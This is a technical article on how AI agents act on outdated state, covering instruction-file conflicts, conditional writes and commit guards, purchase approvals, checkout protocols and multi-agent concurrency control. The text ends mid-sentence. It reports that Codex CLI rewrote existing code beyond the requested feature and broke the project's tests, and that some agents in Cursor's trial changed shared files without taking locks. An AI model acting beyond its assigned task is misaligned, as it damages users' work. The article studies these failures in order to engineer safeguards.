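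Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with such conflicts, each with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each kind of conflict occurred in both directions, so that a model's general preference for something like `logging` wouldn't affect the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol worked on every project twice, with and without an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code where it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each conflict.

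| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the instruction file | 90.1% | Not above 8.6% |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

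Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and reported it, but followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the instruction file as a user instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction and covers this specific conflict.

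But following the file may be reasonable. A line that asks for `print` could be an outdated description of the code, or it could be a decision that the team has made but not yet carried out. If the team had just decided to switch, Claude Code would have been right to use the new convention and mention that the old code differs, and the extra sentence would have led it to the wrong choice. Xu and Wu made the file the outdated source in all 40 projects, so they didn't test this case.

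Claude Code followed the file less than half the time when choosing how to store amounts of money, where a wrong choice can cause calculation errors. Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend, because the user had asked only for a new feature and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites.

Outdated instructions are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed since they were added. In another study, 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. The extra sentence may therefore be a good default for a project whose instructions nobody maintains. An agent could also check the project's version history. If the code switched to `logging` after someone wrote the line about `print`, the line is probably outdated. If the line is newer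 than the switch, it is more likely a rule that the code doesn't follow yet.

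## Making a purchase or record update conditional on the state that justified it

An agent with an up-to-date context can still buy a ticket at the wrong price, because the price can change after the agent last checks it. Rereading the page just before clicking leaves less time for a change but doesn't rule one out. If the order includes the condition "only if the price is at most $600", the airline's server can check the price and record the sale in one indivisible operation, so the price can't change in between. Such a condition is a commit guard. The server refuses the action if the condition doesn't hold at the commit, the moment the action becomes final.

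In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used a PostgreSQL database to compare checking a record before a write with putting the condition in the write itself. One program reread and checked a record, then wrote to it unconditionally. When the researchers placed a harmful change between the check and the write, this program made the unsafe write in all 1,600 trials, as did a program that never checked. Programs that put the right condition in the write made no unsafe writes. But when changes arrived at random times, rereading worked almost as well as a conditional write. At most 0.2% of writes after rereading were unsafe, compared with 66.0% of unchecked writes in one of the busiest settings.

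### Version numbers and If-Match

Databases have long used optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981. A transaction, meaning a group of reads and writes that must take effect together, does its work without locking anything. At the end, the database checks whether anyone has changed an item in the transaction's read set, the items whose values it relied on. If nobody has, the database makes the writes final. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the transaction. The method is called "optimistic" because it is designed on the assumption that conflicts are rare enough for occasional restarts to take less work than constant locking.

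The smallest operation of this kind is compare-and-swap. A program supplies an expected value and a new value, and the computer stores the new value only if the current value matches the expected one. No other operation can change the value between the comparison and the write.

Web services offer the same protection through two HTTP headers. The server sends an ETag, a short token identifying the record's version, with each record. The client returns this token in an If-Match header when it updates the record. If the record has changed in the meantime, the server rejects the update with the error "412 Precondition Failed", according to the developer documentation of TRANSCOM, the US military's transportation command.

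Suppose an agent keeps the seat count for a small tour operator, and a customer wants two seats:

| Step | What happens | Record afterwards | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the count | 4 seats, ETag "v17" | 200 OK, with the count and ETag |
| 2 | The website sells a seat while the agent reasons | 3 seats, ETag "v18" | |
| 3 | The agent writes "2 seats" with If-Match "v17" | 3 seats, ETag "v18" | 412 Precondition Failed |
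| 4 | The agent reads the count again | 3 seats, ETag "v18" | 200 OK, with the count and ETag |
| 5 | The agent writes "1 seat" with If-Match "v18" | 1 seat, ETag "v19" | 200 OK, with the new ETag |

Without the If-Match header, the server would have stored "2 seats" in step 3 when only one remained, and the operator could have sold a seat it didn't have.

Some shop software supports such checks. Spryker's *Handling concurrent rest requests and caching with entity tags* shows a cart update with If-Match, after which the server rejects any request with the old ETag. According to its *API Updates for August 15, 2024* (2024), BigCommerce added a version number to its cart and checkout interface for the same purpose. But a cart's version doesn't necessarily change when the price of a product in it does, so a check on the cart may not protect the buyer from a price rise.

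### What a guard can test

A version check detects that a record has changed but not whether the change matters. In the seat example, at least two seats were still available at step 3, and the agent had to try again only because it had sent a new total. If the service had accepted the instruction "subtract 2 if at least 2 remain", the first attempt would have succeeded.

Guards differ in how much they compare. The broadest one rejects an action if anything in the whole database has changed. A read-set guard rejects it only if a record the agent relied on has a new version. A condition guard ignores versions and tests the reason for the action, such as whether the price is at most $600. For an agent that read a refundable ticket at $500, the guards respond as follows:

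| Change while the agent reasons | Any change anywhere | Change in the read set | Price at most $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of another flight changes | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| The ticket rises to $550 | Rejects | Rejects | Allows |
| The ticket rises to $700 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The ticket stays at $500 but becomes nonrefundable | Rejects | Rejects | Allows |

At $550, only the condition guard gives the right answer. Needless rejections are a bigger problem for an agent than for an ordinary database program, which can restart in milliseconds without calling a model.

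The last row shows the danger of testing only the condition. If the user needs a refundable ticket but the guard doesn't check for that, the purchase goes through even if the fare has become nonrefundable. A read-set guard detects the change without anyone having to predict it.

A read-set guard needs a reliable record of what the agent read. *REVISE* (2026), a system for agent workflows whose inputs can change partway through, builds this record while each attempt runs on a fixed snapshot of the data. At commit, it compares the record with every revision made since the attempt began. It holds back the effects of tool calls until this check passes, and rejects the attempt if it can't determine what the attempt relied on.

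### Testing guards on matched changes

Zheng and colleagues compared guards on sixteen computer administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. For each operation, they paired harmful changes with harmless ones that were hard to tell apart with a version check.

In one example, an agent reads a data snapshot's record at version 17, sees that the snapshot has passed validation, and decides to promote it, which makes it the snapshot in use. In the harmful case, the validation result then changes to "failed" and the record moves to version 18. In a harmless case, only an audit counter changes, but the record also moves to version 18. In another, a note is added to a separate table and the record stays at version 17. The agent proposes the same action each time, so the results can differ only because of the change and the guard.

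Each method faced 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials without a change, all with scripted actions instead of a model's.

| Method | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | Writes blocked after harmless changes | Safe completion, all trials | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 100% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Read again, then write | 100% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
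| Guard against any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Guard on the record's version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Guard on the condition itself | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

Safe completion means the final state is correct, even if another program produced it. About 20 points of each guard's score come from trials where the guard blocked the action but another program had already done the work.

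The condition guard scored perfectly partly because Zheng and colleagues chose the conditions, the changes and the rules for judging the outcome, so the guard tested the facts that mattered. The 80% also reflects their choice of cases, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record's version. These results show how much worse a version check performs than a complete condition, but not how often developers write complete conditions.

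The version guard needlessly rejects more attempts when more of the changes are harmless. In a second test, sixteen programs each made 20 changes per second while four simulated agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's needless rejections rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. At 70%, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the guard against any change.

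### Keeping the model away from the version number

Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Without a guard, 39.3% of the proposals led to unsafe writes. Each proposal included the version number the model expected the record to have. When the guard used this number, 4.9% of the proposals still led to unsafe writes. When it used the version number the harness had recorded at the time of the read, none did.

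The failures came from models copying the version number incorrectly. If a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal, and a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its proposals led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and their unsafe-write rates were at or below 1.1%. Larger models may make fewer copying errors, but the harness already has the right number and can add it without involving the model.

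A model's confidence could not replace a guard, because it was almost unrelated to whether the action was safe. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence levels.

The message a model receives after the harness rejects its action affects whether it tries the same action again. Zheng and colleagues tested four such messages on 1,839 rejections where every retry would have been unsafe. For this test, they added proposals from a fourth small model, Llama-3.2-3B.

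| Message after the rejection | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

A guard would also reject these retries, so a clear message mainly prevents wasted attempts. The largest gains came from sending the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

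### Conditions that span several records

A version check on one record can pass even when the write breaks a rule that covers several records. Suppose a company allows $1,000 for a trip and stores the flight and hotel bookings separately. An agent sees that neither exists yet and books a $600 flight. At the same moment, a colleague also sees no bookings and books a $500 hotel. Each purchase is within the budget, and neither write changes the record the other is writing, so both version checks pass and the trip costs $1,100. Database researchers call this write skew.

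Including both bookings in the condition doesn't always help. A database may evaluate the condition on a snapshot taken when the operation began, so each side can miss a booking the other is about to complete. One remedy is to keep the remaining budget in a single record that both purchases must update, so that a guard on that record rejects the second purchase. PostgreSQL's strictest transaction mode, SERIALIZABLE, also detects such conflicts, but it took a median of 0.68 milliseconds in Zheng and colleagues' tests, over three times as long as the condition guard.

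In a similar test, an agent may delete a file only while no job refers to it. The references are in a different table from the file's record. Each method ran 100 times with a new reference already saved and 100 times with another program still saving one.

| Condition for deleting the file | Wrongly deleted when the reference was already saved | Wrongly deleted while another program was saving it |
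|---|---|---|
| Test the file's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Also search the table of references | 0% | 100% |
| Lock the file's record first, then search | 0% | 0% |

The lock works only because the other program must also acquire it before adding a reference. Locking raised the median time for an uncontested deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, so the harder part is getting every program that adds references to acquire the lock first.

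If the facts are in separate systems, one database can't lock them all. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a refund whose permitted maximum was in an external policy. They checked the policy, lowered the maximum, and then attempted the refund. A guard that checked only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 runs, while a guard that also checked the policy's version stopped all 100. The runs repeat one fixed sequence, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often it fails in practice.

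### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their condition guards didn't cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it or a second password change that starts while the first is still running. The condition guard let the action through in every trial. The version guard stopped three of the five because the relevant record had changed, but it missed the other two because those changes were in separate tables.

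Leaving a clause out of a condition has a similar effect. Without the clause on permission, the guard allowed every harmful permission change. Without the clause on the record's status, it allowed stale reads for 13 of the 16 operations. For the other three, a different clause happened to catch the error, so an incomplete condition can still pass a test.

The agent's explanation doesn't solve this problem. A model may write that it chose a ticket because it was cheap, without mentioning that it had also seen the word "refundable". Lyu and colleagues' system, ATR, therefore requires conditions that a program can test instead of free-form reasoning, and links each condition to the data it depends on. In their tests, almost every missing critical link let an unsafe action through. When they removed 1%, 5% and 10% of these links, ATR allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions.

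A harness can combine the two kinds of guard to reduce this risk. If the version hasn't changed, the action can proceed. Otherwise, the harness tests the written conditions and checks which fields changed. A price of $550 passes the price condition, but a change to the refund terms, which no condition covers, goes back to the model. Lyu and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for when it's unclear exactly which inputs a decision used. They link the decision to all the inputs it could have used, and a change to any input without a precise condition makes the agent plan again or stops the action. This catches more unstated reasons but causes more interruptions, and it can't catch a reason that depends on something the harness never recorded.

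### Fusing the check and the action

Before these studies of commit guards, Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to measure how often an agent's plan leaves room for a harmful change. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office environments, and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They marked a task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged. By this rule, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

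Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable cases. Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defenses together, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three runs.

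All these figures count plans that a change could invalidate. For example, a task in which the agent reads a contact's address and then sends a message counts as vulnerable even if the address changes only once in ten years. The figures show that agents often rely on earlier reads, but not how often this causes a failure.

A fused tool also may not run as a single operation on the service behind it. If the tool reads a price and then sends an order, the airline can still change the price during the remaining 0.07 seconds. To close that gap, the airline's server has to make the comparison.

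Fusing also doesn't suit decisions that the model has to make between the two calls, such as whether a hotel's reviews suggest it is good for small children. A harness could let the model read the reviews and decide, then use a fused tool that books the hotel only if the reviews haven't changed. But this is another version check, so any new review would stop the booking, even one that has nothing to do with children.

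### Holds and reservations

A service can also give the agent time by promising not to change something. An airline might hold a seat at $500 for 15 minutes, so that the price can't rise and the flight can't sell out while the model reasons and the user approves the purchase. Lyu and colleagues list reservations among the ways to protect a fact that the system carrying out the action can't check on its own.

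A hold removes the risk that the price will change before the user approves the purchase, but adds the risk that the user will answer after the hold expires. If users take 10 minutes on average to approve a purchase and their response times follow an exponential distribution, about 22% of answers (e^(−1.5)) will arrive after a 15-minute hold expires. A 30-minute hold would reduce this to 5%, but the airline couldn't sell the seat to anyone else during that time.

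The service must reject any order that arrives after the hold expires. A check by the harness before sending the order isn't enough, because a hold with one second left will expire if the order takes two seconds to arrive. The agent also has to know whether the airline is holding the seat, the price, or both.

### Approvals that have gone out of date

If a ticket price changes every 10 minutes on average and the user takes 20 minutes to approve a purchase, there is an 86% chance that the price has changed since the agent asked for approval, so the user may have approved a price that is no longer available.

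Lyu and colleagues use the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective item and waits for approval. The refund limit is £100 when the agent asks. Several things could happen before the answer arrives:

| Change during the wait | Right response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and issue the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Issue the refund |
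| The report of a defect turns out to be wrong | Reconsider the request |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| A colleague issues the refund | Block the second refund |

A plain version check would respond to all five in the same way. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a system that started over after every version change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs with a safe change. ATR kept the agent's plan in all of them and released no unsafe action. It checked the conditions in a median of about 11 microseconds. But the 210,000 runs in the full test repeat only 15 cases, with conditions that the developers wrote themselves, and the test didn't use a language model.

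*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison for approvals. One method stored a fingerprint, such as a hash, of the entire state behind an approval, while the other fingerprinted only the facts relevant to the decision. Both detected all 15 outdated approvals in a set of scripted cases. The whole-state method also needlessly canceled one approval in that set and five in a separate stress test, while the narrower method canceled none needlessly. The researchers chose the cases and the rules, and they didn't measure how many repeat approvals a real workplace would need.

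An agent can avoid many repeat approvals by asking the user to approve a condition that a guard can test when the order goes through. For example, it can ask "Buy this refundable ticket for up to $600?" instead of "Buy this ticket for $500?", because a yes to the second question doesn't clearly cover a price of $550.

### What checkout protocols fix

Shops and payment companies are developing protocols that let agents buy things without clicking through a website. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes ACP, a standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Shopify supports, covers similar steps. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works with UCP and adds signed proof of what the user authorized.

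ACP and UCP both use a checkout session, a record on the merchant's side that lists the items, total and delivery options, so the agent works from the merchant's total rather than a price on a web page. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, for example, ChatGPT asks the merchant's server to open the session, and the merchant keeps control of orders and payments. In the payment company Adyen's ACP service, every session update makes the merchant recalculate the totals. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* advises developers to use a cart while the buyer is choosing and to open a checkout session when the final values matter.

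| | Price | Stock | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | The merchant returns the total, and the agent can retrieve the latest session | The merchant can reject a request for an item that is out of stock | In Adyen's service, an expired session returns an error |
| UCP | The merchant returns the total | The merchant reports an error or reduces the quantity | Six hours, unless the merchant sets another time |
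| UCP with AP2 | The merchant and the buyer's side sign the same checkout | The signed checkout lists the items but doesn't reserve them | The buyer's authorization can include an expiry time |

UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) sets a default session expiry of six hours but doesn't guarantee that the price and stock will stay the same during that time. The final request to place the order identifies the session and the payment method but has no field for the total the agent expects. If a merchant raised the total from $500 to $700 just before this request, the agent would have no standard way to make the order conditional on the old total.

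For ordinary purchases, UCP relies on the user to catch this. The agent must pass the checkout to a trusted page where the user reviews the details and places the order, unless the merchant and the agent's platform both support AP2.

The web interface in the April 2026 version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* doesn't list If-Match among its headers either. Each update replaces the whole session, so an agent working from an old copy could undo a change the buyer has since made. The interface does require an idempotency key, a label that identifies repeated copies of a request. If the connection fails after the agent has placed an order, the agent can resend the request with the same key and receive the original result instead of buying a second ticket. The key doesn't protect against a changed price.

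When stock changes, the agent needs to check more than the response's status code. In one of the specification's examples, a buyer asks for 100 pairs of jeans but only 12 are available. The server reduces the quantity to 12, adds a warning and returns "200 OK". A harness that treats every 200 response as a complete success would miss the reduced quantity.

AP2 comes closest to a commit guard on the price. The merchant signs the checkout, including its total, and the user's side signs an authorization called a mandate. In UCP's version, the mandate must contain the full checkout with the merchant's signature. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also includes a hash of the signed checkout. If the airline raises the ticket from $500 to $700, it has to produce a new checkout, which the original mandate doesn't match. A merchant that verifies the mandate will refuse the order, and one that charges $700 anyway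 has no proof that the user agreed to that price.

This works like a version check on the whole checkout, so a rise to $550 also invalidates the mandate, even though the user would have accepted that price. AP2's open mandates instead authorize purchases that meet certain constraints, such as a list of allowed merchants or acceptable items, so they resemble condition guards. Neither kind of mandate reserves the ticket, which can still sell out after both sides have signed.

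A mandate can also remain valid after the user's reasons for signing it no longer hold. If a user authorizes a conference flight on Monday and the conference is then moved, they may no longer want the flight by Wednesday. Setting the mandate's optional expiry time limits this risk without anyone having to write down every reason for the trip.

### When a service accepts no conditions

Many websites offer an agent only a buy button, but the harness can still have ordinary code reread the price just before the click. For a price that changes every 10 minutes, this leaves about a 0.02% chance of a stale purchase, as calculated earlier. The expected loss is about two cents if the mistake would cost $100. If it would cost $50,000, the expected loss is about $11, which may justify a stronger safeguard.

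Sometimes a different service can enforce the price limit. If the user pays with a virtual card capped at $600, the card company declines a $700 charge at the time of payment, even if the airline accepts the order. But the card company doesn't check the refund terms or the date.

A developer's project, *Agentic checkout*, puts similar checks in a digital wallet. The agent gives the wallet a session number and a maximum price. The wallet fetches the session data directly from the merchant, without using the agent's description of the cart, and pays only if the items and total meet the user's rules. This protects against an agent with outdated or false information. The total could still change between the wallet's read and its payment, unless the payment is limited to the approved amount.

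The agent can also choose an action it can undo. It might book a refundable fare, read the confirmation, and cancel if the price is above $600. It then risks the cancellation fee and a delayed refund instead of the full overpayment. This doesn't work for a message someone has already read or a file the agent has permanently deleted.

If the loss would be serious and the agent can't undo the action, the agent can prepare the order and leave the last click to the user. The user also acts on an old observation of the final total, but it is usually only a second or two old.

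## Several agents changing the same state

Conflicts become more likely when the other writers are agents too. Agents that split up a project tend to need the same few files, and each takes a long time between reading a file and changing it. Suppose eight agents share a task list, each updates it every 10 minutes on average, and each update takes a minute of reasoning. By the Poisson formula, there is a 50% chance that another agent changes the list during that minute. For eight ordinary programs that update the list equally often but need 10 milliseconds per update, the chance is about 0.01%.

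Conflicts also cost more, because restarting an agent means paying for its model calls again. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *CoAgent* that agents read far more than they need, often searching a whole code repository, so other agents' changes are more likely to affect something they have read.

### Two agents and one file

Suppose the file `limits.py` in the ticket-booking project contains `MAX_PRICE = 600`, in dollars. Two agents read it at the same time. Agent A has to switch the whole project from dollars to cents, which takes 60 seconds. Agent B has to add a $2,000 limit for group bookings at the end of the file, which takes 90 seconds.

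Either agent could safely go first. If A goes first, B sees that prices are in cents and writes `MAX_GROUP_TOTAL = 200000`. If B goes first, A converts both limits. Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if it has the same result as running the tasks one at a time in some order.

Without coordination, agent B may write back its whole copy of the file after 90 seconds, which restores `MAX_PRICE = 600`. The rest of the project now works in cents, so it treats the limit as $6 and refuses every ticket above that.

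With a lock, A reserves the file before reading it, and B has to wait. After 60 seconds, A saves its change and releases the lock. B then reads the new file and finishes 90 seconds later.

With validation at commit, both agents start immediately. When B tries to save, the version check rejects the edit, so B reads the file again and repeats its work.

Agents that work on separate copies usually each get a Git worktree, a folder with its own branch of the repository. Git combines the branches when both agents have finished. The edits are in different parts of the file, so Git reports no conflict. The merged file contains `MAX_PRICE = 60000` and `MAX_GROUP_TOTAL = 2000`, and groups can now spend only $20.

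With automatic merging, the agents work on a shared file and software combines their edits as they make them. The limit still ends up at $20, unless B happens to reread the file and notices the new units.

| Remedy | What B sees | Time until both finish | Cost of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 90 s | None at first | $6 ticket limit |
| Lock before reading | A wait, then the new file | 150 s | 60 s of waiting | Correct |
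| Validate and retry | A rejected edit | 180 s | 90 s of repeated work | Correct |
| Separate copies | Nothing | 90 s plus the merge | A later repair | $20 group limit |
| Automatic merging | Nothing, unless it rereads the file | 90 s | A later repair | $20 group limit |

Running the agents one after the other would also take 150 seconds, so the lock saves no time here. Retrying takes longer than either. If both agents had changed the same line, Git would have reported a conflict, and someone, often another agent, would then have to work out what each change was for.

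### Agents that hold locks

Cursor, the code editor company, tried locks when it had many agents coordinate through a shared file. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without acquiring the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents accomplished only about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor later reported that more detailed prompts didn't help.

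A harness could avoid some of these failures by acquiring and releasing the locks itself. It would also need a time limit on each lock in case an agent crashes. But a slow agent may still save its work after its lock has expired, so the harness would have to check the file's version as well.

Cursor replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control and found this simpler and more robust, although the agents still had trouble dividing the work. Cursor based this account on its own observations and gave no measured error rates.

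### A test with 900 sessions

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) compares an unprotected system with one that uses locking and one that uses snapshot isolation. In Khan's version of snapshot isolation, agents work without locks, and the system rejects an agent's write if another agent has changed something it read. Khan ran each system 100 times on each of three kinds of task with GPT-4o, for 900 sessions in total.

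In the edit-review task, an editor and a reviewer read the same document and then both write to it. In plan-execute, one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. In triage, a reporter writes a support ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer resolves it. Khan counted a session as stale if an agent read a value, another agent changed it, and the first agent then finished its step.

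| Sessions with a stale read | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 3% comes from agents that only read. In three triage sessions, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version and passed its conclusion to the next agent without saving anything. Snapshot isolation checks an agent's reads only when the agent writes, so it never checked the triager's, and the outdated information reached the engineer. To prevent this, the system would have to check an agent's reads before every handoff, even if the agent has changed nothing.

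Both protected versions dropped the reviewer's write in every session, after the model had already produced it, so the zeros for edit-review don't mean that the agents finished their work. The locking version dropped the write silently, so an agent could continue as if its review had been saved.

Khan designed the tasks to produce different amounts of conflict, so the percentages don't estimate how often real systems fail. He found no stale reads of this kind in 600 recorded sessions from existing multi-agent systems, mainly because few of those agents shared anything they could change. In new tests modeled on common framework examples, he found none in 500 sessions without shared state, but 90 in 100 sessions where a planner, an executor and a monitor used the same workspace.

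Many stale reads were also harmless. Khan repeated individual steps, replacing only the outdated value with the current one. This changed the reviewer's conclusion in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. It changed the editor's in none of 100, because the editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read.

Rejecting outdated writes is not always enough, because an agent may build on work that another agent later withdraws. In a separate test, a supervisor sometimes retracted a plan after another agent had used it. Khan's system tracked these dependencies, so the other agent's work did not survive in any of the 120 sessions with a retraction. Such a system can cancel a stored result but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

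### What a retry costs

Snapshot isolation cost about as much as no protection in the 900 sessions. In a more sensitive comparison, the only difference was that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on plan-execute. Locking raised the average cost per triage session from 0.32 to 0.52 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it more than doubled the cost of triage and raised the median time from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. But these averages include sessions in which the system dropped a write instead of having the agent repeat it.

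In a further test with GPT-4o-mini, agents did repeat their rejected work. The extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of attempts that the system rejected:

extra tokens ≈ 108% × rejection rate.

Each rejection therefore required about one more generation. A 10% rejection rate adds about 11% to the token bill, and a 50% rate adds 54%. The absolute cost depends on how much the agent has to redo, so restarting a long debugging session because one file changed costs much more than repeating a one-paragraph answer.

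### Reconstructing what each agent read

A system has to know which files an agent has read, called its read set, to catch changes to other files the agent relied on. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that works out each agent's read set from the agent's requests, so agents don't have to declare it.

S-Bus sits between the agents and their shared records. Whenever an agent fetches a record, S-Bus logs the version it delivered. When the agent later writes to any record, S-Bus compares every logged version with the current one and rejects the write with a "409" error if any of those records has changed.

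In Khan's example, four agents fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Two of them read version 3 of a database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite for testing, creating version 4. Without S-Bus, the first two would save a migration script and tests for the wrong database, and neither would get an error because each writes only to its own record. S-Bus rejects both writes, so the two agents read version 4 and correct their work.

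In a test where agents planned data pipelines, this check reduced the writes that relied on outdated records from 590 of 639 to none of 638. However, S-Bus can log only what agents fetch through it. In another test, the requests an agent made in a single step covered only 26.1% of the records it referred to in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used. But agents often claimed to have used records that they hadn't, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

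Preventing outdated reads also didn't always improve the result. In 600 runs where each agent wrote its own record, a model judged the final work coherent whether or not the agents had current information. When all the agents wrote to one text, S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including the parts that disagreed. Every result contained contradictions, compared with 85.6% when the last writer overwrote the others.

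### Notifying the agent instead of stopping it

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that lets an agent repair the part of its work affected by another agent's change instead of waiting or starting over. Their example has two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs a company's services. A faulty update has put three services on a bad version. Agent A lists the services and repairs those three. Agent B creates a canary (a small test deployment) of one of the three by copying the version that service currently runs.

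If B reads the bad version before A repairs it, and creates the canary after A has made its list, the canary stays on the bad version even though both agents report success. Giving each agent its own objects to write wouldn't prevent this, because they already write to different objects and B's mistake comes from what it read.

CoAgent handles this as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in an order, such as A before B. The final state should match what they would have produced by working in that order.
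2. The agents then work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately. Each agent sees changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
3. If A changes something that B has read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to B's context. B decides whether the change matters and corrects only the work that depends on it.
4. If B has already changed something that A now needs to write, CoAgent undoes B's change, applies A's, and then reapplies B's if it is still needed.

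Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Otherwise, two agents could correct each other forever, for example if one always sets x to half of y and the other always sets y to half of x.

In the canary case, B received the notice, saw that only the canary's version was wrong, and fixed it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's repair. With locks, the agents deadlocked, each holding a lock the other needed, so the system had to undo B's work and make B wait about 21 seconds. With validation and retry, B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, although only one value was wrong.

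Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same methods ten times on each of ten pairs of tasks:

| Method | Time in the canary case | Average speed on ten pairs | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, with a wrong result | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | 1.04 | Substantially higher |
| Validate and restart | 63.7 s | 0.93 | 1.83 |
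| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent succeeded about five percentage points less often than running the agents one after the other. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Locking led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, mainly because agents read so much at the start. Validation led to an average of 0.95 restarts per trial.

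These restarts repeated an agent's whole task, which helps explain why validation added so much more overhead here than in most of Khan's tests. Each trial had only two agents, both using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Lyu, Zhang and colleagues designed every pair to conflict. With fewer conflicts, simple validation would rarely restart an agent, so CoAgent would save less.

CoAgent also requires each tool to declare what it reads and writes and, where possible, to provide a way to undo its changes. An irreversible action, such as a payment, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished. Ordinary shell commands meet neither requirement, so CoAgent uses a separate model to build suitable tools as the agents need them.

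### Merges that succeed and still break the program

In the case of the group limit, Git combined the two edits without complaint because it compares only text. Research on merging distinguishes four kinds of interference, which *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists as textual, syntactic, build and semantic:

| Kind | Example | What can detect it |
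|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both agents change the same line | Git |
| Syntactic | The combined text has an unmatched bracket | A parser |
| Build | One agent renames a function that the other has started to call | A compiler or code analyzer |
| Semantic | One agent switches to cents and the other adds a limit in dollars | A test of the program's behavior |

Merging edits more often or in smaller pieces doesn't remove the last three kinds. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), several agents work on the same files, and the system merges their edits character by character within two seconds. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which ensures that all copies end up identical, whatever order the edits arrive in. No agent's text is lost, but the texts may not fit together. If two agents define the same function in incompatible ways, both definitions remain in the file and the program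 may no longer compile.

AgentRoom therefore also lets agents claim files. Before writing, an agent requests to claim a file by name. If another agent has already claimed it, the request fails with an error, and the agent's instructions are to choose a different file. A failed claim wastes only one tool call, because the agent hasn't written anything yet.

Without claims, collisions are common even in small teams. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

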